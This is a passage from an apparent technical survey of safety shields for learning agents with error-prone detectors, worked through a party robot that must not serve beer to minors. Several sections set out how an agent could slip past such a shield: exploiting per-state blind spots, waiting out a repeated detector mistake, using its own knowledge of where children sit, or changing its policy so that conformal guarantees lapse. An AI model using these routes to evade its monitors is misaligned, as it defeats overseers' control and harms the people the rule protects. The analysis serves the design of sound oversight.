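Neither paper trains an agent that could gain from getting an unsafe action past the shield. In the 2026 experiments, the agent learned without a shield and received 10 for finishing safely and −10 for failing, so its rewards favored avoiding danger. The experiments also included a search for the error rates within the ranges that would make the agent fail most often, but this changed only the detector, not the policy. The search was also small, with five runs per candidate, and on Obstacle some shields had fewer failures under the "adversarial"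 rates than under random ones.

The 2025 paper comes closer. Its model checker searched all the policies the shield allows for the one most likely to fail, and this policy could depend on the true state as well as on the predicted set. It could therefore steer the agent toward states where perception is poor. However, the model has only 15 states, each with error rates averaged over test images, so no policy could steer the agent toward a patch of glare within one state.

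#### Hidden conditions

Scarbro and Mangal distinguish between a change in which states the agent visits and a change in the detector's error rates within a state. Their ranges still hold when the agent visits different states, because each range applies to a particular state. If the error rates within a state change, the ranges hold only while the new rates stay within them.

This distinction depends on what the model counts as a state. The camera in the earlier example detects 90% of violations in the bright hall and 20% in the dim corner. If the model ignores location, and 90% of the labelled pictures come from the hall, 200 pictures of minors give an estimated detection rate between about 0.77 and 0.88. The true rate in the corner is 0.2, far below that range. With 20% minors, 5% false alarms and β = 0.9, the shield lets the robot serve beer to anyone the camera does not report, because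 it calculates the probability of an adult as at least 0.94. In the corner, the true probability is 0.83, which is below β.

If the model includes location, the 20 pictures from the corner give a range of about 0.06 to 0.44. The shield then blocks all beer there, even for adults. This is safe, but it requires someone to know that location matters.

#### Repeated mistakes

Like the earlier belief updates, the interval model counts a repeated mistake as new evidence each time. In the two-state example, a second report of an adult raises the lowest probability from 0.54 to 0.67, and a fifth raises it to 0.92. If the camera keeps repeating one mistake about a fifteen-year-old, the robot can wait in front of the guest until the shield allows the beer. The simulations did not test this because they drew a fresh report at every step.

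#### What the agent knows and the shield does not

The finite-horizon guarantee also assumes that the agent chooses its actions based on the same history that the shield uses. This was true in the experiments, where the agent's input was its last ten reports and actions, but it is false for a restraining bolt because the agent has its own features.

The age detector from the first section does not report 76 adults and 2 of the 20 minors. An unreported guest is therefore an adult with probability 76/78, or 97%, so the shield allows the beer. But if the robot knows where the children sit and offers beer only there, the shield blocks 18 servings and allows 2, both to minors. This happens even though every estimated error rate is correct. To prevent it, the shield would also have to account for where the guests sit.

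#### Conformal guarantees under a changing policy

The 95% coverage of conformal sets is an average, so they can also have a blind spot. If 1% of the calibration images come from the corner, the sets can be wrong there every time and still be right 95% of the time overall. A robot that moves to the corner would then have no protection.

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) proved in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that conformal prediction can in theory account for any such shift, but the general method is far too slow to compute. They found practical versions for some shifts that an agent's own choices cause, provided the policy is fixed in advance. According to Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) in *Conformal Policy Control*, using the prediction sets to select the policy voids the guarantee.

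Their remedy instead limits the policy by capping how many times as likely any action can be under the new policy as under one already known to be safe. Data from the safe policy determine the cap for a chosen violation rate. If the safe policy goes to the corner 1% of the time and the cap is 3, the new one can go there at most about 3% of the time. To apply this, an authority would need the agent's action probabilities, control over which actions it carries out, and correct labels for past violations, which audits could provide.

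*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) recalibrates in every episode and adjusts the result for the next policy change. This requires knowing how much each policy change can alter what happens, which is hard to know for an agent that someone else built.

### Shielding a temporal rule

Both shields keep the agent out of a set of unsafe states. A temporal rule can be expressed as such a set if the model pairs each world state with an automaton state q, much as the bolt's theorem pairs q with the agent's state. The unsafe states are then those in which q is BROKEN. The world state must include what the robot has just done. Varricchione and colleagues use a similar pairing for masks, but with correct fluents.

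With uncertain detectors, the shield tracks a belief over the pairs, which changes what β means. Under the alcohol rule, each beer for an unreported guest multiplies the probability of KEPT by 76/78, as before. If β = 0.9 and the error rates are exact, the probability is 0.901 after four beers. A fifth would lower it to 0.878, so the shield allows only lemonade for the rest of the evening. As long as no later report gives information about the earlier guests, β limits the risk of any violation during the whole evening. A shield that tested each serving separately would allow twenty such beers, with a 41% chance that at least one went to a minor.

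A later report can still leave the robot with no permitted action. Suppose the camera gets a better view of a guest who has already had a beer, and reports that the guest is a minor. The probability of KEPT falls below 0.9 and every action fails the test, including standing still. The authority therefore has to name a fallback action in advance, such as stopping and calling a person. This is easier at a party than on a taxiway, because a robot that stands still at a party serves no beer.

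Computing the full bounds was feasible for a model with 50 states but too slow for one with 82. The automaton for the two-guest party rule has 17 states, so combining it with even five robot positions would produce a model with 85. An authority would do better to use a separate small model for each combination of prohibition and guest. For the alcohol rule, such a model would be close to the two-state example and would need almost no information about how the world changes, because the violation happens in the same step as the serving.

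A shield also can't make the robot do its duties. Under "exactly one drink", it can block Anna's second drink but can't make the robot bring her the first. The authority still needs the bolt's rewards for that, and false reports can still earn the robot those rewards.
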